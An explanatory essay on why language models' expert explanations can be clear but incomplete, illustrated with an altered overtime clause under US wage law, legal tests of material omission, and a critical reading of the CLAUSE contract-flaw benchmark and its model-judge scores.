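# Clear but incomplete: why language models' expert explanations leave out what matters

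## What clear, complete and accurate mean, shown on one contract clause

People now ask large language models, computer programs that write text in reply to a request, for explanations they would once have sought from a specialist, such as what a clause in a lease means or what a scan result implies. An explanation can fail by stating something false. It can also fail by leaving out a rule, exception, authority or consequence that the answer depends on, even if every sentence is true and easy to follow. Laypeople can see when a sentence is confusing, but they will have trouble noticing an omission because that requires the expertise they were looking for.

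Researchers therefore score how easy an explanation is to follow separately from how much of the needed content it contains. The two scores can differ widely, as changing one word in an employment contract shows.

### One word in an overtime clause

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of contracts with planted flaws. In the original clause of one example from the collection, employees "shall receive overtime pay" at 1.5 times their regular rate for hours above 40 a week. In the altered clause, they "may receive overtime compensation as determined by management."

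Suppose a personnel manager at a US company is about to issue the altered contract and asks what is wrong with it. Below are three possible answers, written for illustration; none of them comes from a model. The short explanation is pleasant to read:

Under the original clause, employees "shall" receive overtime pay, so the employer has to pay it. Under the new clause, they "may" receive it, "as determined by management." Read on its own, the new wording lets management decide whether to pay overtime and how much.

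The dense explanation contains far more:

> The clause says the employer "may" pay overtime, rather than "shall," and lets managers decide whether it is owed and how much. This conflicts with the Fair Labor Standards Act, which requires employers to pay covered, non-exempt employees at least one and a half times their regular rate for hours over 40 in a workweek (29 U.S.C. § 207(a)(1)). Employees cannot waive this right. The Act covers employees who regularly engage in interstate commerce or in producing goods for it. It also covers those whose employer either has at least two employees and annual volume of at least $500,000, or is a hospital, care institution, school or government agency. Bona fide executive, administrative, professional, outside-sales and certain computer employees are exempt (§ 213(a)(1) and (17)). The first three exemptions depend on job duties, payment on a salary basis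 and, in most cases, a salary of at least $684 a week. An employer who underpays owes the shortfall, an equal sum as liquidated damages, and the employee's attorney's fee and costs (§ 216(b)). A court may reduce the liquidated damages if the employer acted reasonably and in good faith (§ 260).

A labor lawyer could work with that. The personnel manager probably could not, at least not on a first reading. The full explanation makes the same points for someone without legal training:

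> The original clause obliges the employer to pay overtime, but the new one leaves overtime to management. This conflicts with the federal Fair Labor Standards Act, which requires at least 1.5 times an employee's regular rate for every hour above 40 in a week. The Act covers you if you have at least two employees and yearly sales of $500,000 or more, or if you run a hospital, care home, school or government agency. Even in a smaller business, it covers employees whose own work regularly involves commerce between states. It exempts genuine executives, administrators and professionals, outside salespeople and certain computer employees. For the first three groups, the exemption depends on their actual duties and how you pay their salary, and most of them must earn at least $684 a week. Employees cannot waive their right to overtime. If you rely on the new clause and underpay them, you owe the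 missing overtime. If they sue and win, you normally owe the same amount again, plus their legal costs. A court may reduce or drop the second sum if you show that you acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think you were within the law. I suggest restoring "shall" and the 1.5 rate.

### The law behind the clause

The *Maximum hours* section of the U.S. Code requires overtime pay and sets both the weekly 40-hour limit and the rate. According to the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #23* (2019), an employer may not average hours over two weeks, so an employee who works 50 hours one week and 30 the next is still owed ten hours of overtime pay. According to the same fact sheet, employees cannot waive this right by agreement with their employer, and the employer cannot remove it by announcing that it will pay only for overtime it has authorized in advance, which is fairly close to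 what "as determined by management" is meant to do.

The US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #14* (2009) describes the two routes into coverage, through the business or through the employee's own work. The main exemptions are in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions* section. The Wage and Hour Division's *FOH Ch22*, a chapter of the handbook for the department's staff, lists certain computer employees alongside them. The US Department of Labor (2026) confirmed the $684 figure in May.

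Under the penalties section of the U.S. Code, the employer would owe the unpaid overtime, an equal amount as "liquidated damages" (a sum that the statute fixes in advance) and a reasonable attorney's fee. If an employee earns $20 an hour and works 50 hours a week, management might use its new discretion to pay the ordinary $20 for the last ten hours. The Act requires $30, so the employer underpays by $100 a week, or $5,000 over 50 weeks. In court that normally becomes $10,000 plus costs, though the U.S. Code's *Liquidated damages* section contains a good-faith exception. Repeated or willful violations can also bring a civil penalty.

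The debt comes from the underpayment. A company that issued the altered contract but kept paying time and a half would owe nothing extra, although the contract would still misstate its employees' rights.

### Clarity, completeness and accuracy

Clarity is how easily a reader can follow an explanation, whatever it covers. Completeness is how much the explanation includes of what a competent expert would need to see, for a stated purpose and reader. Accuracy is whether what the explanation says is true. Roy Choudhury and colleagues define the three similarly, as "ease of understanding," "coverage of key points" and "factual correctness," each scored from 0 to 5.

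The short explanation is accurate. It correctly describes what the new wording does, and it contains no false statements about the law because it doesn't discuss the law. If we added the sentence "Since both sides will sign the contract, the new rule is valid," the explanation would be inaccurate but just as easy to read.

| Explanation | Clarity | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | High | Low | High |
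| Short, with the false sentence about signing | High | Low | Low |
| Dense | Low | High | High |
| Full | High | High | High |

Suppose a labor lawyer lists six points that the personnel manager needs: that the change makes a duty discretionary, which law it conflicts with, whom that law covers, whom it exempts, that employees cannot waive the right, and what underpayment would cost. The short explanation contains one of the six, so it scores about 0.8 out of 5 for completeness. If a reader gives it 5 out of 5 for clarity, its clarity-completeness gap, which is the clarity score minus the completeness score, is about 4.2. The dense explanation contains all six points and scores 5 for completeness. If its clarity score is 1, its gap is minus 4. A gap near zero doesn't show that an explanation is good, because one that is both unclear and incomplete would also have a gap near zero.

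Counting points this way ignores that some matter more than others. A material omission is a missing point that would change a competent reader's conclusion or action. After reading the short explanation, the personnel manager might reasonably decide that the new clause is a bit harsh but gives the company useful flexibility, and issue it. One more sentence, explaining that federal law requires the payment and employees cannot waive it, would probably reverse that decision. Leaving out the exemption for outside salespeople would matter much less if the contract is for hourly warehouse staff, but could be material for a company with a traveling sales force.

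Even the full explanation is complete only for certain readers, because it assumes that the people signing the contract are employees. A company that engages freelance couriers would also need to know which workers count as employees, and the federal test for that has just changed. The US Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act*, a final rule announced on November 19, 2026, replaces the department's 2024 regulations. The new test is whether workers are in business for themselves or depend economically on the company for work. State law may also be more generous than the federal Act, and the full explanation doesn't mention it. People can disagree about how much of this an explanation has to include, but they can't judge whether it is complete without first saying who will read it and for what purpose.

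Whether an explanation is accurate depends on its date. A court struck down a 2024 rule on the white-collar exemptions, but the rule's wording stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until the US Department of Labor removed it in May 2026 and reprinted the 2019 text. An explanation that took its salary threshold from the official code a month earlier could have been wrong. The department's practice on the doubled payment has also changed. It began seeking the payment during its own investigations in 2010, restricted the practice in 2020 and resumed it in 2021. In June 2025 it stopped again, on the ground that Congress had reserved such damages for the courts (US Department of Labor, 2025). The full explanation therefore ties the second sum to a lawsuit. Leaving out that condition would have been defensible in early 2025 but misleading by July.

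### How a model produces an explanation

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer ends. After "employees may receive overtime as determined by," the token "management" would get a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. These probabilities depend on training, in which developers first adjust the model on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well, then adjust it further toward the kinds of answers they want. Many recent models also generate pages of intermediate working in the same way before the answer.

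The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts writing. For the overtime clause, it might consist of the two versions and the question "What is wrong with the new wording?" It might also name the reader, set a length or include the text of the Act.

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, though it can still run to several pages of instructions and definitions. A one-shot prompt contains one, which researchers call a demonstration. It pairs a similar problem with a good answer for the model to imitate. In Roy Choudhury and colleagues' one-shot prompt for conflicts with the law, the demonstration is a clause whose parties no longer agree to act in good faith, only to "attempt to" do so, followed by an explanation of the flaw and the statute it contradicts.

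An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the model's answer. An explanation can cover the subject completely without being faithful. Suppose a model marks the altered clause as flawed and then writes the full explanation above, which gives the manager all the law needed. The model may have marked the clause merely because it has "may" where contracts usually have "shall," with the Fair Labor Standards Act playing no part until the model wrote the explanation. In that case the explanation would be unfaithful, despite being complete. A faithful explanation, such as "I marked this clause because it contains 'may,'" would be nearly useless to the manager.

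But it would be useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the model will catch the next bad clause, such as "Management sets overtime pay at its discretion." The engineer needs to know if the model was reacting to one word. The manager's question is about overtime law, and only completeness and accuracy matter for answering it.

### Who gives the scores

A human expert can grade an explanation by checking it against a list like the lawyer's six points. A written list of criteria or points with scores attached is called a rubric. Expert time is expensive and a study may involve thousands of explanations, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge's prompt contains the explanation, the criteria and usually reference material, such as the original clause, the altered clause and the relevant law. The judge replies with scores and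 sometimes reasons.

A judge produces those scores token by token, like any other text. If its prompt just asks how complete the short explanation is, the judge has to work out without help that a federal statute is missing, and it may miss it. It only has to check the explanation for six specific points if the prompt includes the lawyer's list.

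## Which omissions make an explanation incomplete

A grader can count how many of the lawyer's six points an explanation covers, but someone first has to decide which points belong on the list. The lawyer could have added points about keeping time records or even about how Congress arrived at 40 hours. Every explanation leaves out almost everything that is true of its subject, so calling one incomplete requires a standard for which omissions count.

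### How selective an explanation should be

People leave out most of what they know when they explain things to each other, and Miller (2017) argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems should learn from them. The review draws on a survey of more than 250 social science publications. One of these diagrams the causes of a fatal car accident in a story only a few paragraphs long. The diagram contains over 20 events and 30 causes, but people name only a few of them when they explain the accident.

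People choose which causes to mention based on the alternative they think the questioner has in mind. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving it closed, but useless if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because the heat explains both. People also leave out causes that are normal or already familiar to the hearer. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but we explain the disaster by its faulty seals because oxygen is present at every launch.

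Extra information can also do harm. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the psychologists added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both directions. The effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts were a random selection. Apparently people assume they are given facts for a reason, so irrelevant ones lead them to give less weight to those that matter.

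This research is mostly about why an event happened, and much of it measures which explanations people give and like. The fact that people like an explanation is weak evidence that it is good enough. Miller also reports experiments in which people preferred to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease, even when a combination of diseases was more likely according to the figures they were given.

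Some evidence favors saying more. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues played recommended songs to 17 people with no background in computer science and gave them paper sheets explaining how a program had chosen the songs. The researchers varied the sheets' soundness ("nothing but the truth") separately from their completeness ("the whole truth"). People with the fullest and most truthful sheets got three of the four best scores for understanding the program, while most of the group with middling sheets scored near the bottom. People whose sheets were truthful but sparse also did badly. The researchers had expected the fullest and most truthful sheets to overwhelm people and a middling version to work best.

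Each group had only four or five people, so that ranking is only suggestive. It also doesn't show that every addition helps. Only two participants mentioned the percentages showing how confident the program was. Fairly few used the flow chart of the whole process, but half of those who did later described the process correctly, a higher rate than for any other sheet. So Miller and Kulesza's team disagree less than they first seem to. A point is worth including if it helps this reader with this question, regardless of the explanation's length.

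Readers' sense of being well informed isn't enough to set the standard. Kulesza and colleagues asked participants to rate separately whether the sheets were accurate and whether they included everything important. The two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Participants with full but oversimplified sheets even rated them slightly more accurate than complete, although the sheets were more complete than accurate.

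### A test for material omission

An explanation contains a material omission if all of the following hold:

1. The explanation serves a stated purpose, such as deciding whether to sign a contract.
2. It is for a particular reader, in a particular position and with a certain amount of knowledge.
3. There are points that would change that reader's conclusion or action, if the reader learned them and weighed them sensibly.
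4. The explanation fails to supply at least one of those points.

Each premise can be challenged. One objection to the first is that people rarely state a purpose. Someone who asks "Is this clause normal?" might be about to sign, hoping to negotiate or just curious, and a critic who picks the purpose afterwards can make almost any answer fail. But listeners can usually infer more than a question states. Miller notes that people are good at inferring the intended alternative from language and tone. A grader can also fix the purpose before reading the answer. If a question fits two purposes that need different answers, the writer can state which one the explanation addresses. For some vague questions, though, there is probably no fact about whether an answer is complete.

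Under the second premise, the same text can be complete for one person and incomplete for another, but once we have fixed the reader, completeness has little to do with taste. A model may know nothing about who is asking, and courts have dealt with a similar problem. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered what a doctor should have told a pregnant woman with diabetes. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. The reasonable person gives us a standard for an anonymous reader, and anything readers reveal about themselves adds to it, as when Mrs Montgomery expressed anxiety about a vaginal delivery.

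The third premise's "would change" may be too strict. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) concerned facts that two companies left out when they asked shareholders to approve a takeover. The court called an omitted fact material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important." Shareholders don't have to prove that the fact would have changed their votes, partly because nobody can establish that with certainty.

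*Montgomery* shows how hard it can be to prove that missing information would have changed a decision, because the answer can depend on which omission is considered. The trial judge found that Mrs Montgomery would not have chosen a caesarean even if she had known about the very small risk of grave injury to her baby. But the doctor had also failed to mention a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck. The doctor testified that Mrs Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean if told of that risk.

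Still, the stricter wording suits the grading of explanations. A court has to reconstruct what real people would have done, often years later and with money at stake, whereas a grader only has to compare what a sensible reader would do after reading the explanation with and without one added point. "Action" also covers more than a yes or no, so a point is material if it would make the reader sign only on a condition or call a lawyer first. A point the reader would consider and then set aside may deserve some credit in a completeness score, but leaving it out isn't a material omission.

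Experts alone shouldn't decide which points qualify. In *Montgomery*, the court rejected the Bolam test for the disclosure of risks. That older test let doctors defend their silence by showing that a responsible body of medical opinion would also have kept silent. Doctors can identify an operation's risks, but which ones a patient should hear about also depends on what the patient cares about. Similarly, lawyers can establish which rules apply to a contract, but they need to know what the reader is trying to decide before choosing which ones to explain.

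As for the fourth premise, an explanation can supply a point without stating it. Anyone who reads about Challenger's seals, for example, can fill in the role of oxygen themselves. We can therefore count a point as supplied if the reader would get it from the text plus what they already know. But graders should be slow to assume that readers will fill a gap correctly. Every participant in Kulesza and colleagues' experiment assumed at some stage that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though their sheets included a full list of its inputs. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations to counter this kind of mistaken inference.

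### Hard cases

Whether an omission makes an explanation incomplete can depend on who asked. Suppose a tenant and a housing lawyer both ask about a lease that lets the landlord enter "at any time," and a local statute requires a day's notice whatever the lease says. An answer that only cites the statute is enough for the lawyer, who can look it up, but the tenant may still think that signing the lease settled the matter. If the answer only tells the reader to insist on a day's notice, the tenant has enough, but the lawyer still needs a citation to the statute.

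Some caveats apply to every contract, such as that a court might interpret the wording differently. Adding such a caveat rarely changes what anyone does, and penalizing every such omission would encourage what the U.S. Supreme Court called "an avalanche of trivial information." But a universal caveat can be material if the reader doesn't know it. For example, a signature generally binds people even if they haven't read what they signed. Someone who plans to sign a contract unread, believing that it therefore won't bind them, needs to know this before signing.

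It is harder to decide whether an explanation must include an exception that applies to one employee in a hundred. The court in *Montgomery* held that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages," because it also depends on how bad the outcome would be and what the alternatives are. The importance of a 1% exception also depends on how many employees the reader is asking about. A manager with 500 typical employees should expect about five to fall under the exception, and will almost certainly need to know about it. With ten employees, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or roughly 10%. An employee who asks about their own pay has a 1% chance of falling under the exception, but if they do, it reverses the answer.

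We can't conclude that every such exception belongs in every answer. If a rule had 20 independent exceptions of this size, about 18% of employees would fall under at least one, but listing all 20 would overwhelm everyone else with exceptions that don't apply to them. When the employee's job is unknown, I would accept a sentence saying that some jobs are exempt and a question about what the employee does. *Montgomery* supports this approach because it treats a doctor's advice as a dialogue.

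An explanation may also leave out that experts disagree. Suppose they dispute whether courts will enforce a clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor. An employee with an offer from a competitor needs to know that the question is open, because their decision depends on the answer. An explanation that presents one side as settled law contains a material omission, even if that side later wins. It doesn't have to cover the whole debate, and if both sides would give the employee the same advice, it can leave the dispute out.

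Sometimes nobody has given the model the decisive fact, such as how many people a company employs. The model can't supply that number, but it can explain that the answer depends on it. If it silently assumes a large company, the omission is material for the owner of a small one. We might not blame the model for lacking the number, but the test is whether the reader has what they need.

Finally, a long answer may include the decisive point but bury it many paragraphs down. In *Montgomery*, "bombarding" a patient with technical information did not count as informing her. For the patient, a buried warning may be no better than a missing one. I would still record this as a failure of clarity, which a grader who checks only completeness will miss. The point is already in the text, so an editor can move it to the top without the subject knowledge needed to add a missing one.

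### Justifying a conclusion or revealing what caused it

As the overtime clause showed, whether an explanation legally justifies a conclusion is a separate question from whether it reveals what led the model to that conclusion. The test for material omission works for both questions if we change the purpose to match. In Kulesza and colleagues' experiment, the "whole truth" was about how the program worked, not whether its recommendations were good.

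Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, examined both questions. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model from 2020, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It scored 0.77 out of 1 on F1, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms. They used two techniques to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for short, connected passages that preserve the prediction on their own and whose removal weakens it. ISR tries several ways of scoring the words in each case and keeps the passages whose removal shifts the prediction most.

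To measure faithfulness, the researchers gave the classifier only the extracted passages and checked how much of its confidence remained. If the classifier is 90% confident in a violation after reading the whole case and 80% confident after reading the extract, the raw "sufficiency" score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.9. They also removed the passages from the case and checked how far its confidence fell. They adjusted both scores against a blank text. MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 on the removal test, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen passages. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, so its extracts were barely better than random ones at preserving the prediction.

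The lawyer who judged the extracts, Expert B, applied a different standard of sufficiency. Expert B read only the extracted passages from ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life, and decided whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to infer one. With ISR, the extracts from nine of the ten documents failed on both counts, and with MaRC seven did. Many extracts were scraps that no lawyer could use, such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5."

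Another lawyer, Expert A, selected passages from the same cases by hand. These selections came to 3,959 tokens and MaRC's to 5,183, yet the researchers found Expert A's far more sufficient. Expert A mostly chose whole paragraphs that preserved the order of events. The lawyer also knew that the court had found a violation, which presumably made it easier to pick the passages that mattered.

MaRC's results are the better evidence that passages can matter to a model without justifying its conclusion, but they don't show exactly what the classifier had learned. It may have relied on legally irrelevant cues, or MaRC may have cut relevant facts into unreadable pieces. The evidence for faithfulness isn't entirely solid either, because neither technique performed best when the researchers removed the highest-scoring words and retrained the classifier. The study also used only ten cases and relied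 on one expert's judgments, and it tested extracts from case files, whereas a chatbot writes its explanations in full sentences.

The experts' guidelines contain a small version of the materiality test. A passage doesn't count as support if the extract omits context that would stop it from supporting the conclusion. Suppose an extract reads "the applicant had no lawyer," but the full sentence continues "until the court appointed one, a month before the hearing." The missing words change what a lawyer would conclude about the fairness of the trial. In a training round, the experts judged individual passages from five cases this way, and by majority vote found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Even trained lawyers working from shared written rules often disagreed about what a passage contributed. Their agreement was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR,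 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

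## The CLAUSE study of flawed contracts

A lawyer's reading of ten cases can't show how far explanations fall short in general. Roy Choudhury and colleagues posted the much larger CLAUSE study in November 2025 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They scored explanations of flaws in thousands of contracts, using language models for almost all the work, from planting the flaws to grading the explanations.

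### Planting 23,955 flaws

The researchers started with two collections of real commercial contracts. CUAD contains a little over 510 contracts from various industries, and ContractNLI contains about 607, mostly non-disclosure agreements. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, rewrite passages so that they conflicted either with US law or with another part of the same contract. Each prompt gave the model a role, such as senior compliance officer, along with a definition of one type of flaw and several examples. They asked for five or six flaws of that type per contract.

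For every flaw, Gemini recorded the wording before and after the change and explained the problem. If the flaw conflicted with a law, Gemini also had to name the law, explain the conflict and supply two links to its text. These records became the reference for grading.

The flaws fall into five types, each with two variants. The definitions and examples below come from the prompts, and the numbers are counts of each kind of flaw in the finished collection.

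| Type | Conflict with the law | Conflict within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The employer only "encourages" meal breaks that some states require (2,472) | Two sections define the same term differently (2,417) |
| Omission | The contract lacks a consumer protection that the law requires (2,111) | One section lacks wording that another relies on (2,498) |
| Misaligned terminology | A term departs from its meaning in a statute (2,864) | The contract swaps between undefined terms (2,636) |
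| Structural flaw | A required disclosure is in a misleading place (1,349) | A clause appears in several places with conflicting implications (2,540) |
| Inconsistency | A landlord has 60 days to return a deposit, when many states allow 14 to 30 (2,711) | Invoices are due in 45 days, but late fees start after 30 (2,357) |

The flaws are spread over 7,514 altered versions of roughly 1,100 original contracts, though Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe the set as over 7,500 real-world contracts.

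Before a flaw entered the collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to confirm that it was a strong contradiction. The model read the old and new wording, Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanation, and either the contract passage that the change supposedly contradicted or whatever legal text the researchers could copy from the linked pages. The researchers told it to answer no when in doubt. CUAD contracts kept an average of 2.73 flaws each and ContractNLI contracts 3.96. If Gemini 2.0 Flash planted as many flaws as instructed, the filter removed about half of them in CUAD and over a quarter in ContractNLI.

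Three researchers in natural language processing then reviewed a sample of 13,275 flaws. Their guidelines used the overtime clause as an example of a flaw to accept. They accepted 98.58% of the sample, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was at least 0.97 out of 1. Because they rejected so few flaws, this means any two of them disagreed on only about a dozen. A legal expert separately confirmed that the types of flaw matter in practice.

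### Finding, explaining and citing

In the main task, a model reads an altered contract, without seeing the original, and lists its flaws. The zero-shot prompt assigns it the role of a senior US attorney, defines the five types and specifies whether to look for conflicts with the law or within the contract. For each flaw, the model must quote the passage and explain what it contradicts and why that is a problem. For legal conflicts, it must also cite the law.

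A program then pairs the model's findings with the planted flaws. A finding counts as locating a flaw if its passage shares at least one sentence with the flaw's. For each pairing, a model judge receives the explanation, the original and altered wording, and the passage that the change contradicts. For legal conflicts, it also receives the name of the law and Gemini 2.0 Flash's account of the conflict. The judge scores the explanation from 0 to 5 on clarity, completeness, accuracy and legal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o each serve as judge.

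The researchers tested both Gemini models, along with OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The models often failed to find the flaws. Depending on the type of flaw, GPT-4o-mini missed 68% to 90% of those planted in CUAD contracts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 42% to 71%. The scores appear to measure only how well a model explained the flaws it found.

Many findings matched no planted flaw, including 45% to 71% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's findings on CUAD. Some of these may have been correct, because real contracts have flaws of their own, which the researchers had no record of.

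### Clarity and completeness scores

These are the average zero-shot scores on CUAD. The gap is clarity minus completeness.

| Tested model | Judge | Clarity | Completeness | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
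| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

GPT-4o scored Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations 4.0 for clarity and 2.5 for completeness, a gap of 1.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same explanations 4.4 and 1.8, a gap of 2.6.

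Both judges scored every model higher for clarity than for completeness, but the size of the gap depended much more on the judge than on the model. Under either judge, the four models' gaps were within 0.3 points of each other, while every gap was about a point wider under Gemini than under GPT-4o. Roy Choudhury and colleagues summarize the result as clarity often above 4.0 and completeness below 2.0, which fits Gemini's scores better than GPT-4o's.

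The averages for ContractNLI are similar, with completeness reaching 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash when GPT-4o was the judge. They are less trustworthy because, for three of the four models, all the printed zero-shot averages for ContractNLI are identical to the one-shot averages for CUAD, 24 numbers in total. This is probably a copying error, so the zero-shot CUAD figures are the safest to use.

Accuracy was also low, at 2.1 to 3.0. The short explanation of the overtime clause was true but incomplete. Many other explanations in this study seem to have been partly wrong as well, so "clear but incomplete" describes them slightly too favorably.

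### How the scores vary with the type of flaw

Roy Choudhury and colleagues' detailed results only partly support their claim that completeness is weak across all models, collections and types of flaw. GPT-4o gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, again zero-shot, the following scores on some of the CUAD flaws.

| Flaw | Clarity | Completeness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, conflict with the law | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
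| Inconsistency within the contract | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Misaligned terminology within the contract | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Structural flaw, conflict with the law | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Omission within the contract | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Completeness is below clarity in every row, but it ranges from 3.6 to 1.5. Other models scored even lower for completeness on omissions within the contract. Llama scored 1.2 when judged by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.5 when judged by Gemini.

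The researchers suggest that models explain conflicts with the law better than conflicts within a contract because a statute gives them something to base the explanation on. The results for ambiguities fit this, but the results for structural flaws don't. On structural flaws, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.5 for completeness when the conflict was with the law and 2.7 when it was within the contract.

Clarity also varies by type of flaw, falling from 4.8 for legal ambiguities to 3.4 for omissions within the contract, so explanations of missing terms were typically both thin and harder to follow. Perhaps models write less clearly when they fail to identify the flaw. Or the judge may have given lower clarity scores to explanations it rated as wrong or thin, in which case the explanations were clearer than their scores suggest and the true gap between clarity and completeness is larger.

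### Citing the law

For conflicts with the law, the judges also checked whether the model had cited the same law as the reference. A citation could match even if it was worded differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best zero-shot result, scoring 12.2% on CUAD with GPT-4o as the judge and 13.7% with Gemini as the judge. On ContractNLI, it scored 7.4% and 8.7%. Llama scored about 9% on CUAD and 6% on ContractNLI.

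It isn't clear whether these percentages include flaws that the model never found. If they do, a model that found half the flaws and cited the expected law for a quarter of those would score 12.5%. Getting a quarter of its citations right would still be poor, but much better than getting only one in eight right.

The test also accepts only one law for each flaw. The altered overtime clause conflicts with the Fair Labor Standards Act and may also conflict with a state's overtime law. A model that cited only the state law would fail, even though a lawyer might find the citation useful.

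### What could have lowered the completeness scores

The judges saw the original wording, but the tested models did not. This is fair for many conflicts with the law. A labor lawyer who read only the altered overtime clause would still know about the federal Act and the rate of one and a half times regular pay, so it is reasonable to grade models against a reference that includes both.

It is less fair for omissions within a contract, because the deleted words may be impossible to reconstruct. Roy Choudhury and colleagues give an example from an agreement under which Valeant promotes a drug for another company, Dova. The original defined a "Detail" as a face-to-face sales presentation and excluded presentations at conventions, but the altered version includes them. According to the reference, this contradicts a later section that requires Valeant to keep records of every Detail.

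But those two provisions are compatible, since Valeant would just have to record its convention presentations too. The conflict is with the old definition, which is no longer in the contract. A model could read the altered version carefully and still be unable to give the explanation the judge was checking for. Flawed test cases like this one would artificially lower completeness scores, and they are probably most common among the omissions, where the scores are lowest.

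Some of the conflicts with the law are also doubtful. In another printed example, the original contract required a company to get a celebrity's written approval before using their name or image in advertising. The altered contract says only that the company "should aim to obtain" approval within a suitable time. According to the reference, this contradicts the Lanham Act, a federal law that prohibits false endorsements, because the company might now use the celebrity's image without consent.

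That would be a violation by the company rather than a conflict between the clause and the Act. The reviewers' own guidelines list, among changes to reject, a similar one in which a company promises only "reasonable efforts" to comply with employment law. A model might explain that approval is now optional and has no deadline, which is what the celebrity most needs to know. It could still lose marks for leaving out the Lanham Act, and its citation would fail.

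Lawyers might have caught such cases. The guidelines asked reviewers whether a practicing attorney would immediately flag the change, which is hard for language-processing researchers to judge. The reviewers also saw Gemini's explanation before deciding, so their near-perfect agreement may partly reflect a shared reliance on it. In slides about the project, Roy Choudhury and colleagues say that AI generated the dataset and that they need their audience's expertise to make sure the validation is correct.

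The way findings were paired with flaws could also have lowered the completeness scores. Suppose a model flags the overtime sentence because it sets no deadline for management's decision. The passage overlaps with the planted flaw, so the judge compares a clear explanation of one problem with the reference for another. The explanation would score well for clarity and badly for accuracy and completeness. The judges also gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the explanation matched the reference, but Roy Choudhury and colleagues don't say that they excluded mismatches from the averages. A mismatch means the model missed the planted flaw, but it doesn't show that the model explains things incompletely.

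Finally, Roy Choudhury and colleagues prompted the models to explain what each passage contradicts and why that is a problem, without telling them who would read the explanations or what for. They criticize the models for not fully explaining the specific risks a flaw creates, which the prompt didn't explicitly request. They don't print the judges' prompt, so it is hard to tell how much this lowered the models' scores.

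To estimate how common bad references and mismatches would have to be to account for the whole gap, we can assume that each one scores 0 for completeness and has no effect on clarity. With GPT-4o as judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 2.5 for completeness and 4.0 for clarity. These cases would have to make up 1 − 2.5/4.0, or about 38% of the total, for completeness to equal clarity in the rest. With Gemini as judge, the figure is 1 − 1.8/4.4, or about 59%. That seems too high for bad references alone, but mismatches could account for a good part of the gap.

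The legal ambiguities are better evidence. GPT-4o gave Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations of these 4.3 for accuracy, so few can have been about the wrong problem. It still scored them 1.2 points lower for completeness than for clarity, and Gemini scored them 1.7 points lower. These gaps are smaller than the headline averages, but much harder to attribute to explanations of the wrong problem.

### What could not have lowered them

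Gemini models wrote the flaws, filtered them, took the test and graded the answers. This could have favored them in the comparison, because the reference explanations are the kind a Gemini model gives. But it seems unlikely to have made the Gemini models look incomplete. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged no more than 2.5 for explaining flaws, even though it had planted and explained those flaws itself.

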